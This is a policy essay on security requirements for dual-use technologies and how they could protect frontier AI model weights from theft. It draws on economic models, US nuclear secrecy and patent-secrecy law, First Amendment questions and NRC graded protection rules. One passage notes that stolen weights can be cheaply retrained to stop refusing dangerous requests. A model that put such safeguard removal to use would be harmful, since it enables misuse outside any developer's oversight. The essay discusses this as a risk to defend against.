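# Protecting dual-use technologies through security requirements: precedents from government and industry, and their use for frontier AI

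## Dual-use technologies and the case for requiring security

A dual-use technology has ordinary civilian uses but can also cause grave harm or give a military advantage. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, for example, but armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. Nuclear fuel, disease-causing microbes, strong encryption and the most capable AI systems are also dual-use. Private power companies, chemical plants, laboratories and software firms hold much of this technology, and governments have for decades required them to protect it from theft and sabotage. Some industries, including the payment card industry, wrote such rules for their own members.

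A security requirement is a duty of this kind, either imposed by law or agreed to by a group of firms. Safety measures guard against accidents, while security measures guard against people who intend to steal, misuse or sabotage a technology. A car has brakes for safety and door locks for security. The two goals can conflict. For example, a fire exit that anyone can open helps people escape but also makes it easier for intruders to get in.

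Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The next-word suggestions on a phone keyboard come from a small set of them. A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds models at or near the most capable level of the day, holds far larger sets, but they are still computer files, and anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model. Training infrastructure is everything a developer uses to train and run models, including data centers, chips, networks, code and staff accounts. A thief who has the weights can use the model without access to the developer's infrastructure. Insider threat is the risk that someone with authorized access will use it to steal, leak or sabotage. Measures that keep outsiders out do little against this threat, because insiders need access to do their jobs.

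### What a thief gains from model weights

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of money, many scarce chips and some of the world's most sought-after engineers. Someone who steals the weights does not have to train the model. They still need computing power to run it, which is expensive at this scale but costs far less than training.

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. When customers use a model through its developer's own service, the developer can block dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Nobody does this on the thief's machines, and a modest amount of further training can stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. This matters most for models with dangerous abilities. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in May 2025 that it could not rule out that its latest model might aid the development of biological weapons (Mitch, Malone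 and colleagues, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND, 2025).

Once a model's weights are stolen, the developer has no way to recall or disable the copies. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft for months, and by then the thief may have passed further copies to people in several countries. The stolen model loses commercial value as newer models overtake it, but years later it can still do whatever it could do on the day of the theft. Theft is not a concern for models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. For other models, security has to prevent the first theft, and whether it does depends largely on how much protection the firm chooses to buy.

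### How much protection a firm buys for itself

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the model that economists commonly start from. A firm holds some valuable information. If it adds no protection, an attack succeeds with probability v, the vulnerability. The firm can spend an amount z on security, which lowers the chance of a breach to S(z). A breach costs the firm L. The firm then chooses z to minimize

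S(z)L + z

which is the expected loss that remains plus the money spent on reducing it. Gordon and Loeb define L as the probability of an attack multiplied by the money a breach would cost. They assume that each further dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite sum brings the chance to zero. It follows that the firm should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, and then stop.

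Some invented numbers show what this means for outsiders. Suppose an attack on a developer is certain to come, so that L is simply the cost of a breach, and suppose that

S(z) = 0.2/(1 + 0.1z)

with money in millions of dollars. Without extra spending the thief has a 20% chance. If the theft would cost the firm 2,000 (that is, $2 billion, mostly in lost business), the firm minimizes 400/(1 + 0.1z) + z. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + 0.1z)² = 40, so the firm spends about 53 and a risk of 3.2% remains. Nobody has been careless here. The firm has cut its expected loss from 400 to about 63, and one more million spent would save it less than a million.

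If the theft instead costs everyone together 50,000, including the firm's own 2,000, the same calculation gives (1 + 0.1z)² = 1,000. The best level of spending is then about 306, which lowers the risk to 0.6%. Moving from 53 to 306 costs the firm 253 and reduces the total expected loss by about 1,265. Only a twenty-fifth of that saving, about 51, goes to the firm, so a board that answers to shareholders will not pay for the increase.

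Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou added externalities to the model in 2015, in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. They split the loss into private and external parts, and showed that the socially best level of spending exceeds the firm's own choice by at most 37% of the expected external loss. In the example, that limit is about 3,500, well above the actual gap of 253.

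The 37% comes from the original article, where Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad families of S the best spending never exceeds 1/e, about 37%, of the loss a firm would expect with no added protection. (The firm in the example spends 13%.) They left open whether the ceiling holds for every S that fits their assumptions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows that it does not, by constructing a case in which a firm should spend up to 50%. The percentage is therefore a poor guide for a regulator or anyone else setting a numerical rule.

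In the article's second family, S = v^(αz+1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys, very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. As vulnerability increases, the best level of spending first rises and then falls back to zero. With a loss of $400,000 and α = 0.00001, spending pays only when v is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. A developer facing a first-rate foreign intelligence service, the attacker at the top of RAND's five-grade scale of protection for model weights, may well be above such a cutoff. It would then be rational for the firm to defend only against lesser attackers. If the loss is 25 times larger, the same ratio as in the example above, the upper cutoff rises from 0.7 to about 0.99. Counting the harm to outsiders can therefore justify defenses that a firm counting only its own losses would not attempt at all.

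Gordon and Loeb wrote that their model is not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. It assumes a decision-maker who cares only about averages, which is implausible when the worst case is a disaster. A cautious decision-maker would spend more. Gordon and Loeb also concede that no simple procedure exists for finding the probabilities. For a frontier model, the illustrative figure of 306 is probably too low, and nobody knows the true S. It is much more certain that a firm that counts only its own loss spends too little, and that the shortfall grows with the share of the harm that falls on other people, than how large the shortfall is.

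### Why liability may not close the gap

An obvious remedy, which needs no inspectors, is for courts to make the firm pay for all the harm that follows from a theft. Its L would then rise to 50,000, and it would choose to spend 306.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explained why this can fail. A party with assets of $30,000 treats a judgment of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. In the example, if everything the developer owns is worth 10,000, full liability leads it to spend about 131, which leaves a risk of 1.4%, more than twice the socially best level. Shavell also found that limited assets can distort which activities a party takes on. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, even though it would not build the plant if it had to bear those losses. Similarly,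 an AI developer may train and store a dangerous model that it would not have built if it had to bear all the potential losses.

Insurance is of limited help. A party with $30,000 in assets that buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of its premium on losses it would never have paid, so it has good reason to buy little or no insurance. A state can make insurance compulsory, which works well if insurers can see how careful their clients are and charge accordingly. Shavell showed that if they cannot, the insured firm takes no care at all, because its premium is the same however careful it is. Insurers can easily check whether a firm has installed a device, but much of computer security depends on how staff behave, which is much harder to check.

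Direct regulation addresses carelessness immediately if the regulator knows which precautions to require. It does not correct the second distortion, because a firm that follows every rule still does not pay for the harm its activity causes. Shavell thought a combination of policies would probably work best.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the largest AI companies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, puts the company's funds on hand at $131 billion. Anthropic could pay the $50 billion in the example in full, although it also has commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power. For a company like that, the limit on assets matters only when the harm is enormous. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors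 its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and no company has enough assets to cover harm on that scale. Smaller developers would run out of assets at much lower levels of harm.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives a stronger reason to doubt that liability can deter rich firms. It names four factors that decide between liability and regulation: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. The third looks decisive for stolen weights. The person who does the damage is the thief, or someone who got a copy from the thief. To recover from the developer, a victim would have to show that the model contributed to the harm, that the copy came from the theft, and that poor security made the theft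 possible. Most victims could not, so even a rich firm could expect to escape most suits and would have little reason to fear them.

Developers understand their own systems better than governments do, but governments know more about what foreign spies can do. Inspectors have to be paid even when nothing goes wrong, whereas courts are needed only after something does, but inspecting a handful of frontier developers would hardly strain a national budget. Shavell concluded that the state should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. The theft of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon seems to be such a hazard.

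### Rivals in a race

Security takes time as well as money. Engineers wait for access, reviewers hold up changes, and some convenient ways of working disappear. Mitch and colleagues argue that companies racing to build more capable systems may come to see security as slowing them down, and that a developer has even less reason to invest in it if it believes its peers are not investing. They cite former employees of frontier developers who described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by a wish not to slow down. These accounts are better evidence that the pressure exists than of how much protection the companies gave up.

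To add a race to the invented example, suppose that every dollar a firm spends on security also loses it two dollars to competitors. The firm now minimizes S(z)L + 3z. With its own loss at 2,000, it spends about 27 instead of 53, and the risk rises to 5.5%. Its rivals do the same. If a rule requires all of them to take the same measures, none falls behind the others, the extra cost disappears, and each is willing to spend 53 again. This is why a firm may sincerely want a requirement that it would not adopt alone. However, the rule has to cover all the serious competitors, and a national law does not cover foreign ones. Even without the race, firms would still spend less than 306, because they do not count the harm to outsiders.

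Anthropic's prospectus contains a hint of this reasoning. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will host embedded outside evaluators on its own, but will carry out the rest of its "Pacing the Frontier" proposals only if the whole industry does. The parallel is loose, because those proposals concern the pace of AI development rather than protection against theft. Still, a company with $131 billion on hand is telling investors that it will not take on certain burdens unless its competitors do too.

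### The case against requirements

Opponents of regulation argue that frontier developers have reason to protect their weights without being required to, because the weights are their most valuable asset. Several leading developers have published security frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, and Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that many of these firms have the money and expertise to carry them out. Anthropic devotes part of a risk report to the security controls on its weights.

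This argument is strong, and the model helps show how strong. If the firm's own loss is 20,000 rather than 2,000, which is not absurd for a company that took in $16.8 billion in a single quarter of 2026, it will spend 190 on its own. That lowers the risk to 1% and closes most of the gap. Competition can even increase spending, since a thief with a choice of targets will probably rob the least protected one, and each firm wants to avoid being that target.

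Self-interest is a weak basis for security because a developer's loss from theft depends on who steals the model. A commercial rival takes customers. An intelligence service or a terrorist group may never sell anything, in which case the developer loses little while everyone else is exposed. Developers therefore have the most reason to guard against commercial rivals, the thieves who worry the public least. Developers' frameworks are also not binding, and Mitch and colleagues point out that they differ in how developers assess a model's abilities, which thresholds trigger stronger security, and which controls developers promise.

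Opponents also argue that strict requirements could slow all developers, even wealthy ones, and give an advantage to foreign competitors, such as those in China, who may not face similar rules. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic itself warns investors that tighter AI regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let companies in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. Prospectuses list even unlikely risks, so this warning is weak evidence that the effect would be large. But a requirement that did put careful developers behind careless ones abroad would defeat part of its own purpose.

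Security requirements can also favor large firms. A security team, an audit and a secure building cost much the same whether a company has fifty employees or five thousand. Spending $50 million would barely affect Anthropic but could bankrupt a start-up. Exempting developers whose models fall below some level of capability would reduce this problem, but where to set that level would be contentious. Mitch and colleagues raise concerns that requirements would slow development and reduce competition, but do not measure either effect. The case for intervention also has little evidence behind it, because there are few recorded AI security failures at private firms that did great harm to the public.

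Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much harm outsiders would suffer. Some experts think it would be small; Meta's chief AI scientist at the time called fears of societal threats from advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous". If they are right, a theft might cost the firm $2 billion and everyone else only $500 million. The best level of security spending would then be $61 million, against the $53 million the firm would choose anyway, and the $8 million difference would be too small to justify an inspectorate. If the harm to outsiders runs to tens of billions of dollars or more, the firm would spend far too little, and the costs of regulation would have to be very large to outweigh the benefit. In the US industries that Mitch and colleagues compared, the bodies in charge had concluded that market forces were not enough.

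### The levers a state can pull

A government that reaches the same conclusion has six main ways to act:

- Secrecy: it can forbid people to disclose certain information, including information that private researchers produced themselves.
- Protection of materials: it can oblige whoever holds a dangerous substance to guard it, count it and report losses.
- Vetting: it can check the background of people before they get access, and bar those who fail.
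- Contract conditions: it can refuse to buy from, or share secrets with, firms that do not meet its security terms.
- Export licenses: it can require permission before a company sends a technology abroad or shares it with foreigners.
- Backing for industry standards: it can give legal force to rules that an industry has drafted for itself, as the United States did for the companies that run its electric grid.

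## Secrecy by law: nuclear information and inventions

Most government secrecy covers information that the government itself owns, produces or controls. An official who decides that releasing a document would harm national security marks it secret, and everyone who holds it must then protect it. A chemist who discovers something dangerous in a private laboratory is outside this system. The United States has made two exceptions, one for nuclear information and one for inventions in patent applications. Both allow the government to prohibit people who have never worked for it from disclosing such information.

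### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved control of atomic energy from the Army, which had run the wartime Manhattan Project, to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The bill at first allowed scientific information to be shared fairly freely. While Congress was debating it, news broke in February 1946 that Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet embassy clerk in Canada, had defected, and lawmakers learned that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had passed atomic information to Soviet agents. They tightened the bill and renamed its "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information". *Security Classification of Information* (Quist, 2002) recounts that the final act carried the Manhattan Project's rigid controls into peacetime.

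The act called the protected information Restricted Data. Since a revision in 1954, the term has covered all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has removed from the category.

Nuclear information that fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, until an official releases it. Lawyers call it "born secret" because no official has to classify it first, as one must with ordinary information. The rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* therefore apply even to any person who "might generate" Restricted Data.

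It is a crime to pass Restricted Data to someone else with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Prosecutors seldom use this provision. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of possible controls on AI, points out that a public trial can expose more secrets than the original leak did, and that prosecutors usually charge even leaks of nuclear data under the general Espionage Act.

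The 1946 act left little room for private industry, since a power company could not lawfully see the data it needed to design a reactor. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company that needed secret data on civil uses of atomic energy could apply for an access permit. Its staff could see the data once the government had checked their backgrounds, and the company had to guard its documents to government standards, much as defense contractors with facility clearances (official permission to hold classified information) do today. The 1954 act still defined secret data broadly, but it let many more people see the data lawfully.

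A system that makes information secret by default also needs a way to release it. According to Quist, officials gave little thought to the principles for doing so until near the end of the war. The first big disclosure was the bombing of Hiroshima, from which every government learned that a fission weapon works. Six days later the US government put an official history of the project on sale, and by the end of 1945 four reviewers had cleared about 500 documents. The 1946 act allowed release only if it would not adversely affect the common defense and security. Under the 1954 test, which is still in the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, officials may release data that "can be published without undue risk", so they can accept a small risk for a benefit such as civilian nuclear power. The Department of Energy, which inherited the commission's role, keeps a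 running list of what it has declassified.

### The SILEX process

In 1992 Australian scientists developed SILEX, a way to enrich uranium with lasers. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Bombs need a higher share than reactors do, but a better enrichment method is useful for both. The United States and Australia signed a cooperation agreement in May 2000 so that SILEX's owners could bring the process to the American market.

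On June 26, 2001, the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) declared parts of this laser enrichment process to be privately generated Restricted Data. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) reported that this was the first time in over twenty years that the government had used the Atomic Energy Act in this way, and called the step a highly unusual infringement on freedom of speech. Secrecy News later described SILEX as the only such case, but corrected this after the department's head of classification recalled at least one other, also involving laser enrichment.

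Australia also classified the process, and the commercial project continued under both countries' security rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a laser enrichment plant in North Carolina. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that arms control advocates, including FAS itself, objected that the process could help nuclear weapons spread. The commercial plans then shifted to Paducah, Kentucky. According to *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*, a short history of the project, the company behind the plans agreed in 2016 to buy over 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium from the Department of Energy as raw material.

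The owners of SILEX had good reason to cooperate, because they needed the government's approval to enrich uranium in the United States. Their case therefore gives little idea of what happens when the holder of a secret wants to publish it.

### Secret patents

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to exploit an invention for a limited time in return for explaining publicly how it works. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to block both the disclosure and the patent, even when a private person developed the invention with private money.

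Defense agencies give the patent office a list of sensitive technologies, and staff there screen every application against the list. They send any matches to the agencies concerned, such as the Navy or the Department of Energy. If the head of an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order, according to a patent office notice in the Federal Register (2025). While the order lasts, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent.

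The type of secrecy order determines what the applicant may still do. The mildest restricts exports but allows disclosure for legitimate business purposes. The strictest treats the application as classified, so the applicant must store it securely and show it only to people with clearance. Anyone who deliberately breaks an order risks two years in prison and may lose the right to a patent.

Under the U.S. Code, a secrecy order lasts one year, but the commissioner must renew it whenever the agency certifies that the national interest still requires secrecy. There is no limit on renewals, and one application from 1936, for a device for encoding messages by hand, stayed secret until 2000. The applicant can appeal an order to the Secretary of Commerce.

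An applicant can claim compensation from the agency for the damage the order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the two sides cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for the rest. Proving the loss is difficult, because the applicant has to put a value on a product that no customer or investor was allowed to see. FAS's *Invention Secrecy* documents one suit, which the inventors Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic brought against the Air Force in 2014 and settled the next year for $63,000.

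The patent office counted 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024, according to FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in fiscal 2020, and 145 of the 356 were of the mildest type. The only available figure for fiscal 2025 is a total of 6,543, from a weaker source, a video titled *Your patent sucks*.

Few of these orders apply to people without government ties. There were 43 of these "John Doe" orders in fiscal 2018, none in 2024 and, by the video's count, 18 in 2025. FAS (2018) calls them constitutionally suspect because they are prior restraints, meaning orders that forbid speech or publication in advance. The act also leaves a gap that matters for software companies, because a company that keeps its methods as trade secrets instead of filing for patents never triggers a review.

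### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1978 the editors of *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, commissioned the journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had taken five undergraduate science courses and had no security clearance. Over six months he toured weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission, interviewed employees and worked out a design for a hydrogen bomb. The editors sent the department a draft in March 1979 and refused its request not to publish, so the government sued to stop publication.

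The government argued that the article was born secret, so it did not matter that Morland had worked it out independently. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Government lawyers said this case was different because those papers were history, whereas the hydrogen bomb was a current weapon, and because the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed injunctions. The magazine answered that everything in the article came from public sources. A physicist at a government laboratory swore that any competent colleague could derive the design from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors.

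American courts presume that prior restraints on publication are unconstitutional. Under the Pentagon Papers standard, the government has to show that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the government did not allege immediate danger, only that publication would make it substantially more likely that other countries would get thermonuclear weapons, or get them sooner. Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin still granted an injunction, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could open the way to thermonuclear annihilation. In effect, he accepted more doubt about whether and when the harm would occur because the possible harm was so large.

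The injunction lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports on hydrogen bomb design on the library shelves at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The government said it had declassified them by mistake. Scientists at another laboratory complained that the government's own court papers had confirmed that Morland's design was broadly correct, which nobody could otherwise have known. Then Chuck Hansen, a programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, described a similar design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The department classified the letter and obtained an order barring a student newspaper in California from publishing it, but the *Madison Press Connection* printed it on September 16. The government dropped its cases, and Morland's article appeared in November.

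No higher court has ruled on whether the born secret rule is constitutional. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still serves as precedent, but Mark and Scher stress that it does not bind other courts. Although the government won the argument, it failed to keep the secret, which several people had worked out in different ways.

### Spies and rediscovery

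Secrecy has sometimes worked very well. In 1940, before any law required it, the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues held back papers on fission. One paper contained a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist, whom Mark and Scher quote, thinks the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

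The Soviet Union was harder to keep secrets from. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with full access at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Wartime controls had been at least as strict as those in the 1946 act. They could not stop an insider determined to share secrets, although they made it possible to punish Fuchs afterwards.

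Espionage probably saved the Soviet program a year or two. Its scientists already knew the basic physics, and President Truman acknowledged to Congress in October 1945 that the essential theory was widely known. In 1955 they tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb, which most historians believe they designed largely on their own. Britain, China and France later built hydrogen bombs too.

Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy may still have had some indirect success, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons and no terrorist group is known to have one. Control of materials probably contributed more, because a group with a correct design still cannot build a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

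### Whether model weights are speech

Congress could in principle declare the weights of the most capable AI models secret, as it did nuclear data, or require a license to publish them. Opponents would challenge either law under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. They would have a weaker case against a rule that only requires a developer to guard weights it already wants to keep private, because the rule would not stop the developer from publishing anything it wants to publish. The constitutional question matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

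The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or model weights are speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers use to train and run models, because people write them in readable languages, discuss them and teach them in universities. They do not expect courts to protect weights, because nobody can read or debate trillions of individual numbers, and the purpose of those numbers is to instruct a machine. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reaches the same conclusion about weights.

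Barthold (2026) comes close to the opposite view in *AI + 1A*, arguing that the First Amendment protects what AI systems produce because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. In Barthold's view, it also protects a company's choices about training data and guardrails as a form of editorial control. This argument is about outputs and design choices rather than weights, but the weights encode those choices, so a court that accepted the argument might find it hard to treat the weights as merely functional. Mark and Scher concede part of this, noting that a skyscraper's fire exits can be separated from its decoration, but the function of a language model is to produce expression.

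For someone drafting a law, it may not be necessary to settle the question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections regardless. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts have required of other licensing schemes:

- The law must set clear standards for granting or refusing a license.
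- The agency must decide promptly.
- The applicant must be able to take a refusal to court.
- The government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal.

Clear standards and speed could be difficult to achieve. In mid-2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* described a "new ad hoc licensing regime" for American models, and officials who decide case by case would find it hard to show that they follow clear standards. The government's own procedures make speed difficult. Mark and Scher estimate that an agency can need more than 200 days just to get approval for a new form that collects information from companies, and it might need a new form each time its safety tests changed. They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from several of these procedures.

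A court would also look at what the rule targets. If the rule applies regardless of what a model outputs, the government has to show only that it is substantially related to an important interest, and courts have often upheld restrictions on software on this basis. If it singles out particular content, such as instructions for making biological weapons, the interest must be compelling and the rule narrowly tailored to it. Such a rule could still survive. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to train two designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either group was about to attack. Mark and Scher infer that the government could act on a future danger from published weights without waiting for a disaster. But Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings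 has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher also examine the more ambitious idea of classifying AI research itself, on the model of the Atomic Energy Act. They compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. Congress would authorize certain agencies to classify types of research, including work done outside government, and publishing classified research would carry penalties like those for leaking other secrets. The aim would be to keep dangerous methods from rogue actors and foreign rivals, who could use them to build their own models without stealing any weights. They call this a sound policy but do not argue that it should take priority over others.

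They also provide much of the argument against it. An order to stop a researcher from publishing would be a prior restraint of the kind that courts almost never allow, and the lower standard that might save a licensing scheme would not apply. In the *Progressive* case, the government could point to a weapon that had already destroyed test islands. Writing in September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI and found no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative risk, even one to human survival. A classification law would therefore have to specify the evidence that justifies each restraint.

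Secrecy would be harder to enforce for AI than it was for nuclear technology. A researcher can share a new training method from a laptop, and others can try it without needing a material as scarce as plutonium. Secrets leak even from the ordinary classification system. In 2023, Top Secret assessments of the war in Ukraine circulated on the chat service Discord, and Jack Teixeira later pleaded guilty to leaking them.

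Secrecy also hinders research. In September 1945 the physicist Samuel Allison told reporters that if wartime controls stayed in force, nuclear scientists might start studying the color of butterfly wings instead. Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas argued in 1946 that America's lead in nuclear weapons could only be temporary, and that freer research would do more than secrecy to keep the country ahead. AI researchers who could not publish or discuss their work might likewise move to other subjects or other countries.

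A law covering a few named techniques would be easier to defend in court than one covering all data on a subject, as the Atomic Energy Act does. But officials would have to recognize a dangerous technique before anyone published it.

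## Graded protection of nuclear material and hazardous chemicals

Regulators use graded protection, which means matching the strictness of security to the harm that loss of an asset could cause. A thief has to carry plutonium or highly enriched uranium out of a building, and guards can prevent that, but guarding every gram of nuclear material as strictly as a weapon would be wasteful. A university laboratory may hold only a few grams of plutonium, and a fuel plant may hold tons of uranium that nobody could turn into a bomb without enriching it further.

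### Categories of nuclear material

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear facilities in the United States, sorts special nuclear material into three categories. The cutoffs are in the eCFR's *Definitions*, part of the online Code of Federal Regulations. The strictest rules apply to Category I, which starts at a "formula quantity". To find out whether a site holds one, the operator counts its plutonium, its uranium-233 (another isotope that can fuel a bomb) and the uranium-235 in any uranium enriched to 20% or more:

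grams = uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)

A total of 5,000 or more is a formula quantity. Plutonium and uranium-233 count for more because a bomb needs less of them. For example, a site with 2,000 grams of uranium-235 and 1,300 grams of plutonium is in Category I because its total is 2,000 + (2.5 × 1,300) = 5,250. Either material alone would put it in Category II. If the operator shipped out slightly more than 100 grams of the plutonium, the site would drop to Category II.

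For a site that holds only one kind of material, the cutoffs are as follows:

| Material | Category III | Category II | Category I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | over 15 g | over 500 g | 2,000 g or more |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | over 15 g | over 1,000 g | 5,000 g or more |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 10–20% | over 1,000 g | 10,000 g or more | never |
| Uranium-235, enriched to less than 10% | 10,000 g or more | never | never |

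Ten kilograms of uranium-235 can therefore fall into any of the three categories, depending on how enriched the uranium is. An operator cannot avoid a category by spreading its stock over neighboring buildings, because the NRC adds up the material at sites it considers close together.

Fixed cutoffs are easy to check, but the rules attached to them can go out of date. The NRC wrote its Category II rules in 1979. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it ordered extra security at fuel facilities in Categories I and III. It did not do so for Category II, because only research reactors held that much material and the NRC dealt with them individually. Some companies now want to run new types of reactors on more highly enriched fuel, which can fall into Category II. The NRC (2026) acknowledged the gap in a rule it proposed in June 2026 and set out new requirements to fill it.

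### The design basis threat

The NRC also sets a design basis threat, the official description of the attacker that a facility must be able to defeat. It has been part of the regulations since 1979, and the NRC reviews it regularly. The version for sabotage that could release radiation applies to power reactors and Category I fuel facilities, while the version for theft of formula quantities applies only to the fuel facilities.

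The public text in the eCFR's *Purpose and scope* describes attackers with military training who are "willing to kill or be killed". They carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may come as one group or as several through different entrances. An employee may help them by passing them information, disabling alarms or joining the attack. The text also lists truck bombs, boat bombs and cyber attacks.

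The public rule does not give the number of attackers, the exact weapons or the size of the bombs. Those details are in restricted documents, which draw largely on intelligence and are open only to people with clearance and a need to know. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) explains that this lets the agency update the details without a new rulemaking, as long as the changes fit the public wording. The restriction also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threat is realistic.

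When the NRC revised the threat that operators must prepare for after the September 11 attacks, some members of the public wanted it to include at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers that day. The NRC refused, noting that one government report had counted four separate hijackings rather than one attack by 19 people. It acknowledged that the FBI had counted a single act by four coordinated teams. It ultimately relied on its own statistical analysis and kept the number secret.

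The government is responsible for defending reactors against some attackers. Under NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, a reactor operator does not have to build defenses against attacks by the country's enemies, so private guards need not be able to hold off a foreign army. The government is also largely responsible for preventing attacks from the air. An activist group petitioned the NRC to require shields that could withstand a jumbo jet, but the agency considered stronger airport and airline security the best protection. In 2009 it did require new reactors to be able to survive the crash of a large airliner without a major release of radiation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012), but it rejected proposals to extend this requirement to existing reactors.

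### Mock attacks

The NRC tests nuclear power plants with mock attacks, which it calls force-on-force exercises. A team plays the attackers described in the design basis threat and tries to reach a "target set". This is a group of equipment that saboteurs would have to destroy together to cause a dangerous release. The plant's guards try to stop the team, and both sides simulate gunfire and explosions.

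The Congressional Research Service reported that 10 mock attacks during 136 inspections ended with the simulated destruction of a complete target set. The NRC had already approved the plants' security plans, so the exercises revealed weaknesses that it had not found by reviewing documents. According to the NRC, the plants promptly added protection.

The NRC has run these inspections since 1991, but in April 2026 its commissioners voted to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Each operator will then run its own exercise while NRC staff observe, which creates a risk that operators will design tests they expect to pass. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* says security inspections under the new approach need about half the resources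 they did before, and argues that 25 years of experience allow inspectors to focus on the issues that matter most.

### Layers of defense and material accounting

Nuclear sites rely on defense in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that no single failure lets an intruder through. At a Category I plant, a thief might have to get past a fence at least eight feet high and topped with barbed wire, a cleared strip with nowhere to hide, the walls of a locked building, and finally a windowless vault.

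Barriers can only delay a determined attacker, so they have to hold until armed guards arrive. If intruders need eight minutes to get from the outer fence to the vault, and guards need five minutes to respond to an alarm, guards alerted by a sensor at the fence arrive with three minutes to spare. If that sensor is broken and the next one is four minutes from the vault, they arrive a minute late. Early detection by sensors, cameras and alert staff therefore matters as much as thick walls.

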